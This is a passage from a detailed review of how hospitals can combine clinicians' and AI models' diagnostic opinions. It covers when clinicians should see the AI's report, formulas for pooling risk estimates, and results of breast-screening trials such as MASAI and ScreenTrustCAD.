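The second readers were nevertheless more willing to overrule the AI than to overrule a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues found that, when the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. This was mainly because the second readers rejected its false alarms. They also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers but no correct marks by a human first reader.

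These radiologists were far more sceptical than those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, probably because the two groups had different reasons to trust the AI. Dratsch and colleagues began by showing their radiologists ten correct suggestions. Sossavi and colleagues told their second readers how accurate the AI was and gave them a page on its common mistakes, and the readers then saw many false alarms. What a hospital tells clinicians about a model beforehand can affect how much they trust it, but scepticism about false alarms may also lead them to dismiss real cancers.

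Knowing who had read first seemed to help. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. In the paper's summary, this is attributed to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the results are for knowing the first reader's identity, whether AI or human. The high number of cancers may also have made everyone more alert than in ordinary screening.

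Another result suggests a risk in unblinded reading in general. First readers, human or AI, missed a cancer in 52 of the paired readings, and the unblinded second readers found only 20 of these. The study had no blinded second readers for comparison, so some of the cancers they missed may have been hard to see.

### Whether committing first makes clinicians stubborn

Answering first made no difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so their claim of "clear evidence" that clinicians should answer first is too strong. People who have written down an answer may also defend it when they should change it.

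In the veterinary study, the radiologists who committed to their decisions before seeing the AI's report later changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions, and they revised 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

In the published results, the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists' final decisions were right on 90%, where "right" means agreeing with the majority of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The two disagreed on 11% of findings. A finding is either present or absent, so one of them was right in every disagreement. The AI must therefore have been right alone on about 7.5% of findings and the radiologists on about 3.5%. By this estimate, the radiologists were wrong and should have given way to the AI in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained.

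Committing first can explain only a little of this, because both groups gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists who saw the AI from the start still disagreed with it on 9% of findings, and by the same calculation they were wrong in about two thirds of those.

The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues were more willing to revise. After seeing the model's opinion, they improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. They received a written comparison of their reasoning with the model's and had to either revise or keep their original answers. The veterinary radiologists saw only a percentage and sometimes a red triangle beside each finding. Committing to an answer first may therefore do less harm if the clinician then has to respond to the model's reasons.

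### When each order works better

Whether clinicians see the model's report before or after committing to a diagnosis can change which mistakes they make without changing their overall accuracy. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, clinicians are right for 80 of every 100 patients, and the model's errors are unrelated to theirs. Clinicians who see the report first accept 75% of its correct objections and 50% of its wrong ones, while those who commit first accept 50% of the correct objections and 25% of the wrong ones.

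| Model's own accuracy | Correct objections | Wrong objections | Final accuracy, report first | Final accuracy, clinicians commit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 24 | 78.5% | 81% |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 84% | 84% |
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 89.5% | 87% |

With a model that is right 80% of the time, clinicians make 84 correct diagnoses whether they see its report before or after committing to their own. The model corrects 12 errors and causes 8 if they see the report before committing, and corrects 8 and causes 4 if they see it after. A study that measured only accuracy would find no difference between the two orders, even though different patients would be harmed.

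Deferring to the model improves clinicians' accuracy only if the model is more accurate than they are, and otherwise can reduce it. In most of the timing experiments, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, which favours showing its report early. But two clinicians who agree are usually more accurate than either of them alone. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are right in about 86% of the cases on which they agree. A model that is more accurate than each clinician might therefore be no more accurate than the two when they agree, which is a reason to have them commit to their judgments before seeing its report. How much they gain on the model by agreeing is uncertain, because the cases on which clinicians agree are easier and the model will probably do better on them too.

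The best order also depends on which mistake is more harmful. In *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, Dai and Singh (2024) used a mathematical model in which the first diagnosis influences the next. In their model, consulting an AI after the specialist reduces missed diagnoses but can increase false alarms. They therefore recommend that order for high-risk patients and having the AI screen low-risk patients first. They also conclude that doctors should sometimes not use AI for patients at intermediate risk. That conclusion comes from their assumptions about anchoring, including that the specialist's diagnosis can influence the AI's, which would not happen if the AI's report were independent.

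Urgent alarms are an exception to having clinicians record their own opinions before they see the model's report. If a model detects signs of a life-threatening condition, waiting for two doctors to do this could do more harm than influencing them.

### When several clinicians commit

In all of these timing experiments, each clinician committed to an answer alone. None tested how two or three clinicians who had agreed on an answer respond when they see that the model disagrees, which is the question that matters most when clinicians already agree.

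A group might be harder to persuade than one person, because its members support each other and changing one's mind means disagreeing with colleagues in front of them. It might also be easier, because one member who takes the model's conflicting report seriously could get the others to reconsider. Single doctors improved their answers in 36% of cases, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a team would do so at the same rate.

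Until someone tests this, the hospital could have each clinician record an opinion before hearing the others' or seeing the model's. After reading the report, each would privately write down whether it had changed their mind, before the group discussed the case. For the patient who might have pneumonia or a blood clot, one doctor might note that the model's point about recent surgery justified a scan, before a consultant could dismiss it. This procedure is an inference from the evidence on single clinicians. It also takes time, so a hospital might keep it for cases where a wrong diagnosis would be serious.

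### Keeping unaided skill

Clinicians who always see the model's report first get less practice working without it. The best-known evidence that this matters comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths. Before they had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

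The fall of six points is large, but the study was observational. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed when the AI was introduced, so the figures don't prove that the doctors lost skill. The task was also different, since a colonoscopist has to search live video, while a screening reader can look at a mammogram again.

Loss of skill could also make clinicians more dependent on the model. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who were right only when the AI was right had been less accurate than the others before they saw its suggestions. This suggests that the clinicians who most need help may be the least able to recognise bad advice, though it doesn't show that using AI had reduced their skill.

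Recording an opinion before seeing the model's report keeps clinicians in practice, though none of these studies tested whether that is enough to preserve their skill. The hospital can also compare these first opinions with later diagnoses to see whether unaided accuracy is falling over the years. A fall wouldn't always mean lost skill, since clinicians who know that a model will check their work may put less effort into their first opinion.

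## Combining the opinions by a rule

Once the clinicians and the model have recorded separate opinions, the hospital can combine them with a formula instead of a discussion. Seniority and persuasive wording have no effect on a formula. But someone has to choose the formula, and different formulas can lead to different decisions about the same patient.

### Votes

Under a majority rule, each of n participants votes 1 to act (for example, to recall a woman) or 0 not to, and the hospital acts if the votes add up to more than n/2. The rule needs no data on anyone's past accuracy. But if three clinicians agree, they outvote the model three to one, even when they share a mistake that the model might have caught.

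Under a quorum rule, the group acts if at least k participants vote to act. With k = 1, the model's flag alone is enough, so the hospital acts on all of the model's correct objections and all of its false alarms. The hospital needs past cases with known outcomes to choose k sensibly. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) applied majority, quorum and weighted quorum rules to radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. Under all three rules, groups found more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms, but the groups did not include an AI.

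*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which one person and an AI judge the case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. It found that keeping the judgments independent gave higher accuracy. The tree saves time, since most cases need only one person. But its result is the same as a majority vote between two people and the AI, so two clinicians who would agree with each other still outvote the AI.

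### Averages

Averages take account of how sure each participant is. Suppose three clinicians put a patient's risk of a disease at 10%, 15% and 10%, and the model puts it at 70%. The plain average is:

**p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n**

This gives 26%. The alternative is to convert each risk to log-odds, average those, and convert the result back:

**L = ln(p / (1 − p))**, and back again, **p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))**

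The four log-odds are −2.20, −1.73, −2.20 and +0.85. Their average is −1.32, which converts back to 21%. The log-odds scale spreads out risks near 0% and 100%, so the clinicians' low estimates affect the result more than they do in the plain average.

Both averages give the clinicians the weight of three independent opinions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their opinions together are worth only about 1.5 independent ones, so each clinician gets a weight of 0.5 and the model a weight of 1. The weighted average of the log-odds is then −0.89, a probability of 29%.

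Now suppose a scan would settle the diagnosis, and the hospital considers a missed case three times as bad as an unnecessary scan. It should then scan when the risk is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

| Rule | Combined risk | Scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three of four are below 25% | No |
| Plain average | 26% | Yes |
| Log-odds average | 21% | No |
| Plain average, clinicians count as 1.5 | 35% | Yes |
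| Log-odds average, clinicians count as 1.5 | 29% | Yes |
| Separate evidence, 10% of such patients have the disease | 79% | Yes |
| Separate evidence, 30% of such patients have the disease | 6% | No |

The last two rows use the method from the earlier example of the blood clot, which multiplies the odds instead of averaging them. In log-odds, it starts from the base rate, L₀, and adds the distance that each participant has moved from it:

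**L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₀) + … + (Lₙ − L₀)**

If 10% of similar patients have the disease, a clinician who estimates a 10% risk has found no evidence for or against it. The model's estimate reflects strong evidence for the disease, and the combined risk is 79%. If 30% of similar patients have the disease, each clinician's 10% estimate reflects evidence against it, and the evidence from all three outweighs the model's.

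Multiplying the opinions together is right when each person has separate evidence, but averaging is closer to right when they are all judging the same evidence. Clinicians and a model that look at the same scan have mostly the same evidence, so multiplying their opinions would make the result far too extreme.

However, one overconfident participant can dominate an average of log-odds. If the first clinician had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the plain average would have fallen only from 26% to 24%, but the log-odds average would have fallen from 21% to 8%. An answer of 0% would make the combined risk 0% whatever anyone else thought, so a hospital that averages log-odds should limit how extreme an answer can be.

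The hospital can't tell from the four numbers which rule is best. It has to test the rules on past patients, and should choose one before it sees a new patient's numbers. Otherwise staff could pick whichever rule supports the decision they already prefer.

### Weights based on past accuracy

*Making better decisions in groups*, a review, recommends weighting votes by each voter's reliability. For independent voters choosing between two equally common answers, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). A clinician who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39. Three such clinicians who agree have a combined weight of 4.16, so a model could outvote them only if it was right more than 98.5% of the time. If the three count as 1.5 independent opinions, their combined weight is 2.08, and a model that was right more than 89% of the time could outvote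 them.

To set these weights, the hospital needs each participant's record on the same kind of case. It may have thousands of answers from the model but only a few dozen from a given doctor. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) handles this problem by giving all physicians one shared weight.

The rule combines ranked lists of diagnoses. A diagnosis scores the weight of the doctor or model that made the list, divided by its rank on that list, and the group's list ranks diagnoses by total score. Suppose three doctors each list pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a model lists the clot first and pneumonia third. If each doctor and the model have a weight of 1, pneumonia scores 3.33 and the clot 2.5, so the clot stays in second place, where someone may notice it. The clot would come first only if the model had more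 than 2.25 times a doctor's weight.

Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a set of training cases. Every participant starts with a weight of 1. In each case, participants who are right gain the fraction of the group that was wrong, so the rule rewards them for knowing what the others don't. In a group of four, a model that is right alone gains 0.75, three doctors who are right when the model is wrong gain 0.25 each, and nobody gains anything if all four are right.

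### What mixed groups achieved

Pooling physicians' diagnoses improves accuracy even without AI. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* reports that individual physicians were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for groups of nine whose ranked lists were pooled by a formula.

Zöller and colleagues added language models to such groups. They used 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had entered in an app for 2,133 written cases, and gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest.

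Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician to any model still improved its results. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The table shows how often physicians listed a diagnosis that the models left out, and vice versa.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who listed it, and in what share of the misses |
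|---|---|---|
| A language model | 34% to 54% | One physician: 30% to 38% |
| A language model | 34% to 54% | Five pooled physicians: 55% to 65% |
| One physician | 49% | A language model: 31% to 51% |
| Five pooled physicians | 22% | A language model: 17% to 32% |

The last row comes closest to clinicians being wrong together. Five pooled physicians missed the right diagnosis in 22 of 100 cases, and a model would have listed it in about four to seven of those. That is enough to be useful, but far fewer than the results for single physicians would suggest, because models also tend to miss the cases that five physicians miss.

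Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what a hospital could expect. The app's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, and more than half of the physicians were still in training. The models are also old. The most accurate model gained the least from adding physicians, so today's models may gain less.

Groups don't always beat their best member. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues pooled more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. They used either a majority vote or the most confident doctor's answer. Either rule could beat the best doctor in the group only if the doctors were about equally accurate; otherwise, following the best doctor worked better.

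### When the model is much more accurate

If a hospital should follow the best doctor in a group of uneven skill, perhaps it should also follow a model that is far better than its clinicians, since their votes could add little but error. In *RareLens* (2026), a system for rare diseases succeeded at every stage of the task in 21.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for physicians who used it and 0.8% for physicians without it. Averaging the physicians' answers equally with this system's would probably give worse results than using the system's alone.

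A weaker opinion can still help if it makes different errors and the rule gives it the right weight. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when this holds. They asked 145 people and five image classifiers to sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, but only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier.

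They also derived a formula for the accuracy of the best possible combination. With two equally common answers, each participant's accuracy converts to a number z on the normal curve (80% becomes 0.84, and 95% becomes 1.64). For a human with z_H and a model with z_M, whose scores have correlation ρ once the true answer is taken into account, the combined value is:

**z = √((z_H² + z_M² − 2ρ z_H z_M) / (1 − ρ²))**

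The table applies this to clinicians whose joint opinion is right 80% of the time. The equal-weights column shows the result when the rule averages the two scores.

| Model alone | Equal weights, ρ = 0.4 | Best weights, ρ = 0.4 | Best weights, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| 95% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| 98% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 98.2% |

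With equal weights, adding the clinicians' opinion makes a 95% accurate model worse. With the best weights, it does no harm, but it helps less as the model improves. At a correlation of 0.4, the benefit disappears when the model reaches about 98% accuracy, because the ratio of the clinicians' z value to the model's then equals the correlation. The objection is therefore right about simple votes and averages, and nearly right about any rule when the model is much more accurate than the clinicians and makes similar mistakes.

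Steyvers and colleagues used a stricter test of whether mixing is worthwhile, requiring a person paired with a classifier to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. The mixed pair passed only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. A slightly weaker classifier could still be a better partner for a person than a second person. The pictures weren't medical, and everyone saw the same thing, but clinicians can examine the patient, so they may have facts that even a much better model lacks.

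### Whether clinicians can do the combining themselves

Hospitals usually leave the combining to a clinician who sees the model's answer and makes the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat the stronger partner by 0.46 when that was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

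Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. On bird pictures, people were more accurate than the AI (81% against 73%), and the two together reached 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This is weak evidence against pooling rules, because a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. It is better evidence that people waste much of a strong model's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The gap was smaller in the trial by Everett and colleagues. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier account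 of that trial, reports that the model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the doctors who worked with it.

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) found more encouraging results in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They showed 21 endoscopists 504 videos of growths in the bowel and asked which were adenomas. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists saw the same videos with an AI's diagnosis. Their accuracy, checked against laboratory examination of the tissue, rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right, and to change their minds when they had been unsure or the AI seemed confident.

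Reverberi and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists and the AI together outperformed either alone, but this depends on how they score the AI. If they leave out the cases where its output seemed uncertain, the AI was right 84.9% of the time, which is better than the endoscopists with its help. If they count uncertain outputs as errors, its accuracy was 72.9% when the endoscopists interpreted the output and 79.3% when a computer did. These lower figures are the fairer comparison because the endoscopists' own "uncertain" answers also counted as errors. Even then, the endoscopists with the AI's help were less than one percentage point more accurate than the AI as interpreted by the computer.

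### Learning whose opinion to use

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why radiologists don't gain more from AI. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions made assessments better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was unsure.

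Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how the radiologists used the AI's predictions. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyses the same data alongside a new experiment, also finds this. Second, they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray, so a shadow that both had noticed could be counted twice. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI, whereas counting shared evidence twice can leave them worse off.

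Their solution is a learned rule that decides who should handle each case, which computer scientists call learning to defer. In its simplest form, for a case with features x:

**use the model if P(model is right | x) > P(clinicians are right | x); otherwise use the clinicians**

If some mistakes are worse than others, the rule compares expected harm instead. Agarwal and colleagues used a rule based on the AI's prediction and the cost of the radiologist's time to assign each case to a radiologist, to the AI, or to a radiologist assisted by the AI. It gave most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to both. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to the assisted radiologist.

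In this study, an answer counts as right if it agrees with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. A rule trained this way learns whose answers resemble the experts', even where those answers repeat any mistakes the experts share.

A hospital could add the clinicians' agreement to the features in x, so that the rule can learn when to choose the model's opinion over theirs. But it would be difficult to find enough data. If the model disagrees with unanimous clinicians in 5% of cases, 10,000 recorded cases provide only 500 examples, and the hospital would need to know who was right in each. Those examples would also be spread across different diseases and types of patient. Until the hospital has enough examples, it could send these disagreements to a human arbiter instead.

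### Calibration, and what happens when something changes

Averaging risk estimates makes sense only if each participant is well calibrated. For example, among all the patients to whom a participant gives a 70% risk, about 70% should have the disease. To check calibration, the hospital needs each participant's past estimates and the patients' true outcomes, with enough cases of the disease to compare estimates with outcomes at both high and low risks.

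It can then correct an estimate p to p′ with a formula fitted to those cases:

**ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))**

The number a shifts all the risks up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. In the four-opinion example, suppose the model was well calibrated at a hospital where 20% of patients had the disease, but only 5% have it here. If patients with and without the disease otherwise look the same at both hospitals, the model's 70% should be 33%. With the clinicians counting as 1.5 opinions, this correction lowers the combined risk from 29% to 18%, and the patient no longer needs the scan.

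Good confidence ratings make a rule more accurate. On the most distorted pictures, Steyvers and colleagues' combinations were right 63.6% of the time when the rule used only each side's answer, and 74.8% when it also used both sides' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes. In the endoscopy study, unaided diagnoses were right 85.3% of the time when made with very high confidence and 64.4% when made with very low confidence.

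Doctors' confidence ratings are not always this informative. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) found that general practitioners' confidence tracked their accuracy in one data set but not in another. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the 227 radiologists' X-ray assessments and found that AI raised their accuracy only from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI.

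The ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for almost every diagnosis suggest that a language model's stated confidence may be nearly useless. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* instead uses perplexity, which is higher for answers to which the model assigns a lower probability. Its rule also learns how strongly the human's and the model's judgments are correlated. But perplexity needs calibration too, and a hospital may not be able to obtain it from a commercial model.

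A rule can go wrong as soon as the model or the clinicians change. The hospital should recheck the weights and the calibration whenever it tests a new version of the model. Clinicians change more gradually and without any announcement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it or become less willing to question it. Either way, weights set in the first year would be out of date by the second.

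Clinicians who read the model's report before giving their own estimates can distort the result without anyone noticing. Suppose the three clinicians in the example see the model's 70% first and therefore give risks of 30%, 35% and 30%. The same weighted rule now gives 47% instead of 29%, although nobody has found new evidence, because the rule counts the model's opinion once directly and again through the clinicians.

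Learned deferral can also make its own failures hard to detect. If the rule sends a type of case only to the model, the hospital stops collecting clinicians' opinions on those cases and can't tell whether clinicians have become the better choice. The hospital could avoid this by sending a small random sample of every type of case to both, then comparing their opinions with the outcomes once those are known.

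## What trials of AI as second reader show

Breast screening programmes have tested several ways of combining readers with a model, each on tens of thousands of women. The model's role varied, though people often quote the results together. In each of the three main studies below, the model received only the images, so its report was independent of the readers. The studies differ in whether the readers' decisions were also independent of the model.

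| Study | Type of study | What readers saw of the model's report before deciding | What happened when the model gave a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised trial | The score from the start, then any marks | Two radiologists read the case instead of one |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Three separate readings for every woman | Nothing | Two radiologists discussed the case, with the marks in front of them |
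| NHS study of Google's model | Simulation on old mammograms, then a silent live run | Nothing | Nobody acted on it |

### MASAI: sorting cases and showing readers the score

In MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a program whose scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a case. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, report that the radiologists could see the score from the start. When a case scored high enough for the program to mark the images, the radiologists read them first without the marks and then with them. The researchers also told the radiologists to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

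The first five rows of results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
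| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms.

### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI mainly tested whether the AI procedure would lead to many more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. This design is useful when a programme might accept a small loss in return for another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. At the control group's rate, that would mean 211 per 100,000 women instead of 176.

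*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the AI procedure passed.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93) and 27% fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59). Both figures are correct for the women in the trial, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that the AI procedure is unlikely to cause many more interval cancers, but it did not show that the procedure prevents them.

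The 29% rise in cancers found at screening is much harder to explain by chance, but its benefit is uncertain. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, but by the end of follow-up 420 cancers had been diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Most of the 65 extra cancers would probably have stayed undiagnosed for about two years without AI. Some would have been larger by the time the next mammogram revealed them. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

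Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that many of the 76 additional cancers were worth finding. Of these, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue. The rest were "in situ" cancers, which had not, but the lowest-grade ones, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. Uncertainty about how many of the extra cancers were harmless also affects the sensitivity figures. If all 65 extra cancers are left out as harmless, sensitivity with AI falls from 80.5% to 77%, only three points above the control group's.

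### Why MASAI can't separate sorting from marks

The two groups in MASAI differed in several ways. In the AI group, most cases had one reader instead of two, and readers knew the AI score, saw marks on some images, and were instructed to recall the highest-scoring women. With only two groups, the researchers can't tell how much each difference contributed. They would have needed at least two more groups, one with sorting but no marks and one with marks but no sorting.

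The distribution of cancers gives some clues. These figures from Lång and colleagues cover the first 39,996 women in the AI group, excluding 306 whom the program failed to score.

| Score | Women | How radiologists read the case | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One reader, no marks | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One reader, with marks | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two readers, with marks | 208 | 72.3 |

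The gain in detected cancers probably came from the score, the marks or the instruction to recall, since removing a reader doesn't in itself find more cancers. The women who scored 10 had 85% of the detected cancers, and they had two readers, as they would have had in the control group. Having fewer cases to read may also have left the radiologists more alert.

Lång and colleagues showed readers the score deliberately. They expected readers to miss fewer cancers when they knew a case was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. MASAI is the best evidence that a screening programme can use this influence to find more cancers, though researchers treat it as a danger in experiments on automation bias. The radiologists didn't always follow the program, and recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest 1% of scores, despite the instruction.

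This doesn't show that readers should always see the score first, because no group used the same procedure with the score hidden. The researchers concluded that automation bias had done no harm because false alarms did not increase. But automation bias can also cause missed cancers, if a low score such as 2 makes a reader less careful. Counting the interval cancers among women with low scores would help check for that.

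Hernström and colleagues also suggest that the radiologists got used to the program over time and perhaps came to trust it more. Among the first 80,000 women, the radiologists found 20% more cancers with AI than without it. Among the last 26,000, they found almost 60% more, with 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group (calculated by subtracting the early counts from the final ones). Chance could also explain the increase.

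Other programmes might get different results, because all the readings took place at one centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Second readers in both groups could also see the first reader's decision. In the Dutch comparison of blinded and unblinded double reading, unblinded readers missed more cancers, so AI might have less of an advantage over blinded double reading.

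### ScreenTrustCAD: three readings kept apart

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a model independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists, who could then see the model's score and marks, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Lunit, which makes the model, helped fund the study.

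Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cases each combination of readers would have sent for discussion and how those cases turned out.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases for discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
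| Share of recalled women with cancer | 15% | 17% | 29% | 16% |

With the model in place of the second radiologist, screening found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged and missed 8 that only the second had flagged, a net gain of 11, or 4% (plausible range, no gain to 9%). This was also a non-inferiority study, but its margin was 15% fewer cancers found at screening. The researchers chose 15% because, in an earlier study, the least sensitive quarter of radiologists were 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. AI alone also met this margin, finding 2% fewer cancers (plausible range, 7% fewer to 4% more).

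Even under "AI alone", two radiologists decided whom to recall. They discussed every case the model flagged and dismissed almost three quarters of them. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compares well with individual radiologists but can't match the multi-reader systems of countries such as Sweden and the UK. The discussion stage probably explains much of the better result in Stockholm.

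The radiologists in the discussion also knew whether their colleagues had flagged the case. In a programme where AI did all the first readings, they wouldn't have that information, and might recall more women or dismiss more cancers. The result for one radiologist plus AI has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the discussion could draw on the opinion of the second radiologist, whom the AI is meant to replace.

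The effect on workload depends on whether the model replaces a reader. For every 100,000 women, replacing one radiologist saves 100,000 readings and adds 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the programme would still save a great deal of time. Adding the model to two radiologists saves no readings and adds about 3,400 discussions, but detects 34 more cancers.

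ScreenTrustCAD can't show which arrangement leads to the fewest interval cancers, because each woman had only one outcome, which followed from all three readings together. The table also leaves out any cancers that all three readers missed, so it can't provide true sensitivities.

### Simulating the model as second reader

Kelly and colleagues used old mammograms from five NHS services to simulate replacing one of the two human readers with Google's model.

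| | Two human readers | One human reader and the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total reader time, in ordinary readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.7 | 10.2 | +17.7% |

Human readings fell by slightly less than half because two people still had to read the cases the model couldn't process. The estimate of total time assumes, based on earlier timings, that an arbitration reading takes as long as five ordinary ones. If it took as long as ten, the saving would fall from 32% to 21%. Some services let specially trained radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so the model could save radiographers' time while giving radiologists more to do.

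The last row is for services that arbitrate every recall. In services that arbitrate only disagreements, the rise was 20.2%. For both figures, "detected" means that the case would have gone to arbitration or further tests, and the count includes tumours found up to 39 months later. Kelly and colleagues left the effect of arbitration to a companion study, so the 17.7%, like the simulated gains described earlier, is best treated as an upper limit.

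Other simulations make the opposite mistake. Sossavi and colleagues' review of 13 studies includes three large simulations, covering 642,541 examinations in Denmark, Australia, the UK and Hungary, in which the model replaced the second reader. When the model disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the arbiter's original decision, or the second reader's if there had been no arbitration.

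Suppose both human readers passed a woman with cancer and the model flags her. No arbiter had looked at her case, so the simulation uses the second reader's decision to pass her, and the model's correct flag can't lead to a recall. The simulation can still miss cancers that the second reader caught, if the first reader and the model both miss them.

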